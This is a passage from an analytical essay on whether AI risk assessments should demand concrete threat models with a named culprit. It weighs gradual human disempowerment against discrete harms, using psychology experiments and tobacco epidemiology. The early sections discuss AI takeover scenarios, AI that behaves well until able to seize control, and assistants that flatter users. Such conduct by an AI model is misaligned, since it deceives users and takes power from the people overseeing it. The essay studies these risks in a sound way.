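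Fearnley and colleagues would not add systemic harms, meaning widespread damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. Many of these harms are diffuse. They are also indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and economics, so Fearnley and colleagues think they present "intractable practical challenges" for current methods. They also object that including these harms would stretch the meaning of safety, and they quote a journalist who asked readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help workers who lose their jobs. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli develop this objection, arguing that the word "safety" has spread both to milder harms and to new kinds of harm. But going from physical to psychological harm also adds a new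 kind, so the objection doesn't establish which new kinds to exclude.

The practical reason is better, but it doesn't separate discrete harms from diffuse ones. Safety engineers already deal with pollution, which is a very diffuse harm. Fearnley and colleagues would include psychological harms such as burnout. Their example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. No single difficult case causes the burnout, and it isn't clear what event an engineer would write in the middle of the bow-tie diagram.

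Fearnley and colleagues consider psychological harm manageable largely because researchers have spent two decades collecting more data on mental health and improving the tools for assessing it. Better measurement might make some systemic harms manageable too. An engineer who has to certify a product next month can reasonably leave out harms that current methods can't handle, but a research funder has less excuse, because new methods would never be funded if funders supported only work that existing methods could handle.

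People can also intervene with a less detailed pathway than the argument suggests. A hospital could introduce Dora in some clinics before others and compare burnout among the staff. If burnout rose, managers could return some of the easy cases to the clinicians and see whether it fell. They would need to suspect that the mix of cases affects burnout, but not to know how burnout develops. Somebody must be able to act on the harm, but the manager who changes the mix of cases need not have caused it. The need to intervene therefore justifies demanding an observable and a rough pathway, but it justifies demanding an actor only when the remedy is to stop somebody in particular.

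In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson also argues that people have to prepare for an AI takeover or a coup in advance, because it may be too late to resist once it is visible. If people lose influence gradually, they will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and they will have more capable AI to help them. That would favour putting off work on it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the paper, made a similar point by imagining a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020. The commenter asked whether the group could have done much about it with $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation.

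Waiting for a harm to become obvious is wise only if people will still be able to respond. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of economic, cultural and political influence reinforce one another, which would leave people less able to act as the need became more obvious. Whether that is right depends on the pathway, so more detail could help settle the dispute. One of the paper's co-authors conceded in reply to the commenter that the field is "much less shovel-ready" than work on AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control.

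### Ranking one risk against another

Funders who can't pay for everything need to compare risks, and for that they need some idea of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Someone who says only that AI may erode human influence has told them neither. Without such details, funders may simply give the most money to work on the risks with the most eloquent advocates.

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of the paper's co-authors replied that this set the bar too high, and that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson accepted the point and edited the post. His estimate is still useful for deciding how much attention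 the risk should get, and it supports giving the risk less attention but not ignoring it. If the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI were 10%, for example, a risk ten times less likely would have a 1% chance, and hardly anyone would ignore a 1% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Some tools for comparing harms work only for discrete ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts harm into 13 categories and rates each from negligible to catastrophic. According to its page, the scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Anyone who used the scale to rank all AI risks would put job losses near the bottom, however many people lost their jobs. The comparison needs a common unit, but that unit could be deaths or lost income instead of incidents.

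A probability estimate also doesn't always require a pathway. An insurer can price fire cover from the record of past fires without knowing how each one started. But gradual disempowerment has no such record, so any estimate of its likelihood has to come from reasoning about the steps, which makes the demand for a pathway hard to avoid. The likelihood of an attack depends on who the actor is, because somebody has to want to carry it out. For a harm that nobody intends, the corresponding question is how strong the incentives are. In the case of disempowerment, Davidson asks how hard competition would push leaders to hand over control, compared with their own interest in keeping it.

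### Old risks under a new name

The defenders' last argument is that vagueness can hide one risk inside another. Let D stand for human disempowerment and M for serious misalignment, meaning AI that pursues something its developers don't want. Then

P(D) = P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not M) × P(not M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misalignment is 20%, and that disempowerment follows half the time if misalignment happens but only 1% of the time if it doesn't. The total chance of disempowerment is then 10% + 0.8% = 10.8%. An advocate of work on disempowerment could quote the 10.8%, although misalignment researchers are already studying all but 0.8 points of it. Readers would notice this overlap only if they asked how the disempowerment comes about.

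Davidson makes this argument about the economy, culture and the state in turn. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages too, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money will choose what to consume, and others will copy those who seem to be flourishing. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and Davidson doesn't see why they would compete until they had lost everything when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He finds it much easier to believe that a small elite would end up with nearly all the power. That would be terrible for everyone else, but people already study it as a separate risk.

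Kulveit replied that the argument depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks people could lose power even if no AI is misaligned and no human elite takes over. If an aligned system must do what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, he agrees that disempowerment requires misalignment. But that definition makes Davidson's claim almost a truism, and the criticism lacked detail as much as the threat model did.

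Kulveit also doubted that holding formal power means holding real power. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, as they did in the thirteenth century, but only the thirteenth-century king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. A co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might even give up control knowingly, accepting a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and that each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the rest.

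Other critics asked for trajectories described in as much detail as possible. For example, they wanted the objection that the state will protect people to be answered with a description of what the state might look like in five years. One critic would accept an incomplete and partly arbitrary picture. Another wanted a simple caricature in which every step was plausible and AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, ended up in charge.

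A defender of the disempowerment argument came close to this with a model of two teams, each with people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would win and that its people would lose control.

A sceptic asked why B's condition should cost it much. If B's AI is truly aligned, it can compete exactly as A's does and let people decide later how to use the proceeds. If it isn't, B has to spend time on alignment. Suppose that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that the leader takes everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B stops for a month to work on alignment, it stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6. If that month of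 work succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with its people in control is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a serious loss, but the sceptic regarded it as a failure to align AI under time pressure, not as gradual disempowerment. The two had narrowed their disagreement to whether keeping people in charge sets B back once or indefinitely. A team that gives up 10% of its influence once keeps 90%, while one that gives up 10% every year has about 12% left after 20 years.

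Davidson also tried to write the missing story himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering systems that tell uncomfortable truths. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Leaders are too numerous and distrustful to agree on a halt, partly because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own. The AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson thought changes this large were unlikely, but he found the story more convincing than he had expected and called it a coherent threat model. GideonF (2025) attempted the same task in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, with several of the paper's authors as mentors.

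In this case, asking for detail helped a diffuse risk, and nobody in the exchange insisted on a culprit. Davidson asked about particular people, including presidents and chief executives, but he wanted to know why they would fail to prevent the harm, not whether they would cause it. The worry about hidden reliance on other risks is a strong reason to ask for a pathway, especially one that specifies how well aligned the AI is at each step and who has power at the end, but it doesn't support demanding a culprit.

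Under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors said he could change his mind depending on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring governments in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make binding threats first. Researchers could study a small version of this by having AI negotiators of varying ability bargain with one another and counting the settlements. The results could support either answer, though success in a game would not prove that governments could manage the same.

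### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit has a different explanation for the resistance to gradual disempowerment. He describes "shell games", in which people keep assigning the job of protecting humanity to whichever institution is not under discussion. They say the state will make up for lost wages, and when he questions the state, they answer that democracy will keep it accountable. He also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then turn to a more familiar risk.

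The shell game is a substantive objection. If people's declining usefulness causes the economy, culture and the state to protect them less at the same time, it makes no sense to rely on each to repair the others. A critic can answer by identifying an institution that would keep protecting people who were no longer useful to it.

The flinch explanation is harder to test. When Davidson says that disempowerment reduces to misalignment or concentrated power, Kulveit could call it a flinch, but an attentive reader would say the same thing if it were true. If an explanation counts every objection as avoidance, no objection can refute it, which is the same fault that defenders of concreteness find in vague threat models.

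It can be made testable, though. A detailed pathway should persuade some readers if vagueness is the trouble, but it should make little difference if they are flinching, because they will dismiss the detailed version too. An experimenter could give four groups of readers either an abstract argument or a full scenario, about either disempowerment or an AI takeover. The results would count against Kulveit's explanation if detail removed most of the resistance to disempowerment, or if readers dismissed the abstract takeover story as often as the abstract disempowerment argument.

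The little evidence there is favours vagueness as the reason people reject the argument. Davidson became more sympathetic once he had written out the steps, although he is one person and had chosen to spend days on the subject. A reader of Kulveit's account said that most people who neglect such risks do so because other risks seem more obviously real and offer clearer work, and that this is a more conscious choice than a flinch. Even if Kulveit is right about why his readers reject the argument, that would not show that the argument is correct.

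### Illustrations and forecasts

Defenders of concrete threat models tend to overlook the drawbacks of detail. When asked why there were so few concrete accounts of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. Writers therefore fall back on vaguer stories that may be closer to the truth. He added that any detailed story written in a reasonable time will contain a mistake that a reader with the right background can spot, and that some readers will hold the mistake against the writer's whole view. He also said that it isn't clear what anyone should do with such a story.

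As with the production web, every added detail makes a story less likely to be right. If ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

With 20 such details, the chance is about 1%. Hardly any risk could satisfy a reviewer who first rejects it for being vague and then rejects the detailed version for being improbable.

The critics who said they would accept a caricature were asking for an illustration rather than a forecast. A useful illustration only has to show that each step could follow from the one before and that the ending doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. Readers can check the second point by changing a detail. In Davidson's story, it hardly matters which company first sells a flattering assistant, but the number of companies matters more. He expects power to be more concentrated than the story assumes, which would make it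 easier for leaders to coordinate. Researchers can therefore learn what to watch from an illustration that gets most details wrong.

A critic can also refute a threat model by showing that one of its steps would not happen and that nothing else could take its place. This takes more work than waiting for a predicted date to pass, but Davidson attempted it when he argued that owners of capital would keep their income.

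Discrete risks need the same allowance. Nobody expects a terrorist to follow the exact route in a company's bioweapons scenario, and reviewers who understand attack trees will treat that route as one of many. If the same reviewers treated a gradual disempowerment scenario as a prediction and marked it down for each doubtful detail, they would be showing screening bias, even if both scenarios had equally complete pathways.

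## Experiments on how people judge harms with and without a culprit

Two scenarios with equally complete pathways to harm could still get unequal treatment if intentional damage seems worse. Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in 2013 by describing the same loss to different people and changing only the reason for it.

The first experiment had 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. All read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose, to make the employees work harder for future profits. Participants rated the harm to employees on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who thought he had acted deliberately rated it 39% higher.

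That result could reflect accurate judgment, since workers whose boss has cheated them may really be worse off than workers whose boss has blundered, having lost some trust as well as some pay. This explanation fits the follow-up less well, because its question had a correct answer. Another 55 people read about a water shortage and then briefly saw an itemised list of damage totalling $2,862, with entries such as $600 for lost crops. On average, people who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated the total at $2,753, while people who thought a man had diverted a river on purpose estimated it at $5,120. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the overestimate persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate, and when participants could enter punitive damages in a separate space.

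According to Scientific American, the comparison group read about an accidental diversion, but according to the Association for Psychological Science, it read about a drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared harm with and without a culprit, which is nearly the comparison needed to support the objection to concrete threat models. But if it was an accidental diversion, somebody caused the shortage in both versions and only the intention differed.

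The second group's average was 5,120/2,753 ≈ 1.86 times the first group's. A funder with the same bias would treat an intended harm costing $10 million as equal to an unintended one costing $18.6 million. Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers may overspend on murder and terrorism for this reason, at the expense of problems like malnutrition and global warming. Other psychologists have proposed related explanations for indifference to climate change.

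A funder would probably not make this particular mistake, because a funder can use a spreadsheet, while the participants had to add up the figures in their heads. But most estimates of AI risk involve much more guesswork than a list of crop losses does, so a reviewer's feelings about a culprit could still affect those estimates.

The experiments also concern intention, which is narrower than the demand that a threat model name an actor. A careless engineer is an actor who intends no harm, and nothing in these results suggests that people would exaggerate the damage from a laboratory accident. The results imply that people would give more weight to misuse than to accidents or diffuse harms, and that campaigners could make a diffuse harm seem larger by persuading people that companies were causing it knowingly.

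Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate the harm because they want to build a case against whoever caused it. Their follow-up paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, adapted methods from animal research to measure this motive directly, instead of inferring it from judgements of blame as psychologists usually had. Another team found that wrongdoing also affects how people see the victim. Participants read about a patient in a persistent vegetative state and rated her as more conscious and more able to feel pain if a nurse had unplugged her food supply for money.

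People also judge harm to be less wrong when it is a by-product of an action than when the action inflicts it directly, an older finding that Ziano, Wang and Sany (2021) replicated in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*. Most diffuse harms are by-products, like the exhaust from a commuter's car. But the participants judged how wrong an action was, and someone can think pollution is less wrong than poisoning and still want to spend just as much on preventing it.

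### Knowing which person did it

Having a culprit is different from knowing who the culprit is. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) studied the effect of identifying the culprit in a game about sharing money. Each player could contribute to a group fund that benefited everyone or keep the money and profit from the others' contributions. Contributors could then spend some of their own money to reduce the payout of a player who had kept theirs. They punished more when the experimenters had identified that player, even though they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Self-reported anger accounted for the effect.

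If reviewers reacted the same way, a threat model naming a particular terrorist group would get more attention than an equally serious one about terrorists in general. But both versions of the game had a wrongdoer, so the experiment does not show how people treat harms without one. The players were also choosing whom to punish, which is a different decision from choosing which harm to prevent.

Later experiments often found the opposite. Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* reviews several in which people were more lenient toward identified offenders, including one on minor offences such as littering and another on accusations of sexual harassment. They noticed that Small and Loewenstein's players were punishing someone who had cost them money, whereas participants in the later studies were mostly bystanders. They proposed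 an experiment to test whether identifying the offender makes victims harsher and bystanders more lenient, perhaps because bystanders start to sympathise with an offender they know something about. People who screen AI risks are usually more like the bystanders, since the harm has not happened to them and may never happen to anyone. If this hypothesis is right, identifying the offender might make them more lenient too.

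The best-known research of this kind is about victims. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found that people gave more to one identified person in need than to victims they knew only as statistics, although spreading the money more widely would have helped more people. Writers on risk often cite this effect to explain why slow, widespread harms attract so little help.

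The evidence for it is now weak. Researchers who pooled 41 studies in 2016 found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help that people offered. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for, and

0.05² = 0.0025,

or a quarter of one percent. Maier and colleagues later re-analysed this evidence and, as Blanke and Twardawski report, found moderate signs that journals had favoured positive results and strong evidence that the average effect was absent. Maier's team also repeated the classic study. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of an atlas of replication attempts, lists the outcome as a failure, with an effect size of 0.000 and a confidence interval that ended at 0.003.

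A related effect may have held up better. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that help tended to fall as the number of victims grew. But in two experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, appeals about one victim did not raise more donations or more support for policies than appeals about many. The studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* may help explain these conflicting results. Identifying a child made people feel more, but it did not make them more willing to donate, and in one study it made them less willing.

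Given that gap between feelings and decisions, anger at a wrongdoer may predict what people will fund as poorly as sympathy for a child does. The finding that people overestimate intended damage is more relevant to the objection than either effect of identification, because a funder who misjudges the size of a harm could misallocate money without feeling angry.

### Detailed stories and missing branches

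The demand for a pathway raises a different problem with how people react to detail. An added detail can never make a scenario more probable, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any events A and B. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy and found them among professional forecasters.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The analysts rated the narrower event more than three times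 as likely as the broader one that included it.

No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves. One defence of the second group is that the mention of Poland gave them a good reason for a suspension, which the first group may not have thought of. In that case, the first group erred by failing to imagine how relations could break down. Funders should discount detailed threat models if the story about Poland made people too confident, but if the bare statement made people too dismissive, they should instead raise their estimates for risks presented without a story.

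The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a detailed pathway will look too unlikely to matter. A reviewer who calculates the probability will rate a story less likely with each added detail, but one who relies on intuition may rate it more likely. Davidson's change of mind about gradual disempowerment also seems slightly weaker evidence that the steps in his story were sound, since the conjunction fallacy would lead us to expect it either way.

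In 1993, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to insure their lives for a flight. The average offer was about $14 for cover against terrorism and about $12 for cover against death from any cause, even though the second policy would also have covered terrorism. Terrorism has both a culprit and a vivid pathway to harm, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these led people to offer more.

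A detailed account can also make people overlook what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how often each branch would be responsible. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch.

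Other people saw a tree without three of the named branches. The full-tree group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so anyone who noticed the omission should have moved roughly that share to "all other problems":

7.8% + 39.0% = 46.8%.

The actual figure was 14%. People overlooked most of the missing failures and therefore saw the remaining named branches as more important. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

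Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of faults missing from a fault tree: they trust the tree to be complete, they are unsure which faults belong in which branch, or the missing faults don't come to mind. The third, which psychologists call availability, was a widespread threat to the accuracy of these estimates, and uncertainty about the categories added to the error in some trees.

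A list of AI threat models is a tree of this sort. Suppose a safety team writes detailed entries for bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a final row for everything else. If nobody has supplied a pathway for diffuse risks, they all end up in the final row, and the fault-tree result suggests the team will give that row much too little weight. This is the best experimental support for the objection, and it doesn't depend on how people feel about culprits. It also applies to any other risk the team has left out, including discrete ones.

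An advocate can exploit the same weakness. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. If an advocate splits a diffuse risk into a hundred pathways, each one can fall below a funder's threshold, as calculated earlier, but a reader who sees many of them together may overestimate the risk. Whether splitting helps or hurts the advocate's case therefore depends partly on whether the funder scores the pathways separately.

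Stories do not always narrow people's attention. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people listed possible harms from medical AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. In the control group, three types made up most of the answers: damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Other participants read stories first, and a third group also discussed the stories interactively. The researchers measured the spread of answers by Shannon entropy,

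H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H is 0 if every answer falls into one type and rises as the answers spread out. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories alone, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. These values correspond to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Political and civic harms, many of which are diffuse, appeared only in the group that discussed the stories.

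The difference may come from the tasks. The car owners and forecasters judged a fixed description, whereas the participants in the healthcare experiment had to think of harms themselves. A safety team could use its first few threat models as prompts for finding others before ranking any. The healthcare experiment counted types of harm, though, and a longer list may include many that are unlikely or trivial.

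### Whether one worry displaces another

Some critics complain more broadly that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, and participants in the later studies also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

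The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first study they raised those too, by 0.18 points.

Only the second study gives the critics some support. In it, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce some apparently significant results by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within chance. The drop in the second study was probably due to chance too.

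Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when it tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised public concern, while messages about extinction were poor at mobilising people. Harm to jobs and relationships is often diffuse, so the public does not seem to need a culprit to worry about AI. If safety teams and funders neglect such harms, they are not just following public opinion.

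These surveys provide much less evidence about how money is allocated. A respondent can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million cannot spend all of it on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

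The institutional version needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether, at each step, talk of existential risk causes the effect that critics attribute to it. For example, critics say that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe. Even if the talk did increase investment, someone would still have to show that the extra money drew attention away from present harms.

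The distinction between existential and immediate risks also differs from the one between discrete and diffuse harms. Gradual disempowerment is existential and diffuse, while a fake pornographic video of a particular person is immediate and discrete. Hoes and Gilardi could therefore be right about distraction even if requiring a threat model puts diffuse harms at a disadvantage.

### When the judges are professionals

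Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar question. Professionals have training and more time, and often have to explain their decisions to colleagues. The studies of forecasters and mechanics show that expertise does not remove the errors about detail. The best comparison for judgments about culprits comes from criminal law.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. The judges had worked in criminal law for an average of 19 years. Participants read short stories in which one person harmed another, either deliberately or by accident, and rated the severity of the harm from 1 to 9. The injuries were equivalent in both versions, but all three groups rated deliberate harm as more severe.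 The effect was very large (η² = 0.51; researchers conventionally call values above 0.14 large).

Half of the participants read gruesome descriptions of the injuries, which made the laypeople judge the acts more harshly but made no significant difference to the judges or attorneys. Legal experience therefore seems to protect people against vivid language. Baez and colleagues also describe the professionals as less biased about accidents, because they rated accidental harms as less severe than the laypeople did. For someone comparing risks, this looks worse, because the professionals rated deliberate harms about as high as everyone else and so showed a wider gap between deliberate and accidental harms that involved the same injuries.

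Judges are unusual in this respect because much of their work is deciding what somebody intended. An epidemiologist, who spends years counting deaths that nobody intended, might show a smaller gap. Security specialists are closer to judges because they are trained to think about attackers, and AI safety teams borrowed threat modelling from them. This is a reason to suspect that the choice of reviewers affects which risks pass, perhaps as much as the form they fill in.

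None of these participants was deciding which research to fund. To find out what the concreteness requirement itself does, an experimenter would need professional reviewers to score pairs of proposals with the same expected harm and tractability, one discrete and one diffuse. Half of the reviewers would have to fill in a threat model for each proposal before scoring it. The effect of the requirement on the gap between the two would be

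(discrete − diffuse, with the form) − (discrete − diffuse, without it).

Suppose reviewers who used the form gave discrete proposals an average score of 7 and diffuse ones a 5, while reviewers who did not use it gave averages of 7 and 6. The form would then account for one point of the two-point gap, and the other point would come from the reviewers themselves. The experiments on intended harm are mainly relevant to the reviewers' share of the gap.

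Institutions also differ from individuals in having years to revise their judgments. An agency that at first overlooks a diffuse harm may later hear from people suffering from it or scientists who have measured it, and a second team may catch what the first one missed. But an agency tends to collect data on the risks it has already recognized, so if it leaves a harm out at the start, it may never gather the evidence that would show the omission was a mistake.

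## Tobacco, where harm was shown before its mechanism

Britain registered causes of death long before anyone suspected cigarettes, so doctors could see lung cancer rising before they could explain it. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported that annual deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis accounted for some of the increase. The main suspected causes of the rest were tobacco and air pollution, but nobody could explain how either one turned healthy lung tissue into a tumour. Officials who insisted on a full causal pathway would have had to delay action on both.

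The early evidence against tobacco was statistical. In 1939, the German researcher Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men. Ernest Kennaway's study of British death records, published in 1947, also pointed to cigarettes. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British policy on smoking, Kennaway's work carried little weight because people did not yet accept correlations as a legitimate kind of explanation. That reaction is close to demanding a causal pathway before taking evidence of harm seriously.

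### Patients, then doctors

Doll and Hill sent interviewers to 20 London hospitals to question 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 with other diseases. They matched each lung cancer patient with someone of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study, because it starts with people who have the disease and looks back for what they did differently. The results for men were:

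| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The odds that a man with lung cancer had smoked were about 14 times the odds for a man with another disease:

(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14.

This figure is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers, but the amounts people smoked supported it. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

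Interviewers might have pressed the cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because some patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Biased interviewers would have recorded similar smoking habits for these patients and for those who did have lung cancer, but the recorded habits differed.

Doll and Hill could say almost nothing about the mechanism. The only cancer-causing substance anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide sprayed on the crop. Inhaling seemed to make no difference to the risk, which was odd if smoke was damaging the lungs. They still concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer.

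Knowing the mechanism would have been useful, since if arsenic had been to blame, farmers could have changed their insecticide and people could have gone on smoking. But a smoker in 1950 could have avoided the risk by giving up cigarettes, without knowing which substance was responsible.

Hardly anyone believed the result, Doll recalled in an archived interview from Cancer World (2017), so he and Hill tried a different method. In October 1951 they asked Britain's doctors about their smoking, then tracked who died and from what cause. According to *Mortality in relation to smoking*, a later report on the study, 34,440 men sent usable replies. Because the doctors described their smoking before any diagnosis of interest, neither the diagnosis nor an interviewer who knew of it could bias their answers. Within two and a half years, 37 of the doctors had died of lung cancer, and all of them had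 smoked.

Doll and Hill published the first results of their study of British doctors in 1954. Burney (1959), then US Surgeon General, gave the lung cancer death rates from a later stage of the study: 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Many of the doctors later gave up cigarettes, and over 20 years lung cancer became relatively less common among them, while other cancers did not.

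### Fisher's gene

The most distinguished sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had developed many of the statistical methods researchers were using. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated but offered two other explanations. The early stages of cancer might cause irritation that led people to smoke, or the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

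Fisher had some evidence for the second idea. In German data on male twins, 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data, mostly on women, that included 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Of these, 23 had similar habits, as did 21 of the 26 identical pairs who grew up together. Copying did not seem to explain the resemblance, and genes probably did influence smoking.

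He also pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster among men, although smoking had increased more among women. Doll and Hill had already suggested an answer in 1950, when they noted that most women old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently begun.

Fisher wanted somebody to rule out his rival explanation, which is not quite the same as asking for a mechanism. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he said that Hill had made a good case for further investigation, but that researchers had since mostly repeated the same kind of observation. A detailed account of how smoke causes cancer would have answered him, but the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 without one.

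They asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene raises the risk of lung cancer from r₀ to r₁. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

RR = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)] ≤ p₁/p₀.

RR is largest when people without the gene never get lung cancer, in which case r₀ is 0 and RR equals p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it too. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would fail, because at least 108% of smokers would have to carry it.

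The risk among heavy smokers was even harder for Fisher to explain. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, gives their relative risk in the 1959 paper as 60. For the gene to account for that, no more than one non-smoker in 60 could have it, even if every heavy smoker did.

The gene would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, since RR can't exceed r₁/r₀. Cornfield's team concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

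Even this calculation was generous to Fisher. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines the two conditions, using a study in which smokers had 10.73 times the risk. If a gene is k times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by k, it can produce a relative risk of at most

k² / (2k − 1).

When k is 10.73, this comes to only 5.6. To explain the whole association, k would have to be about 21.

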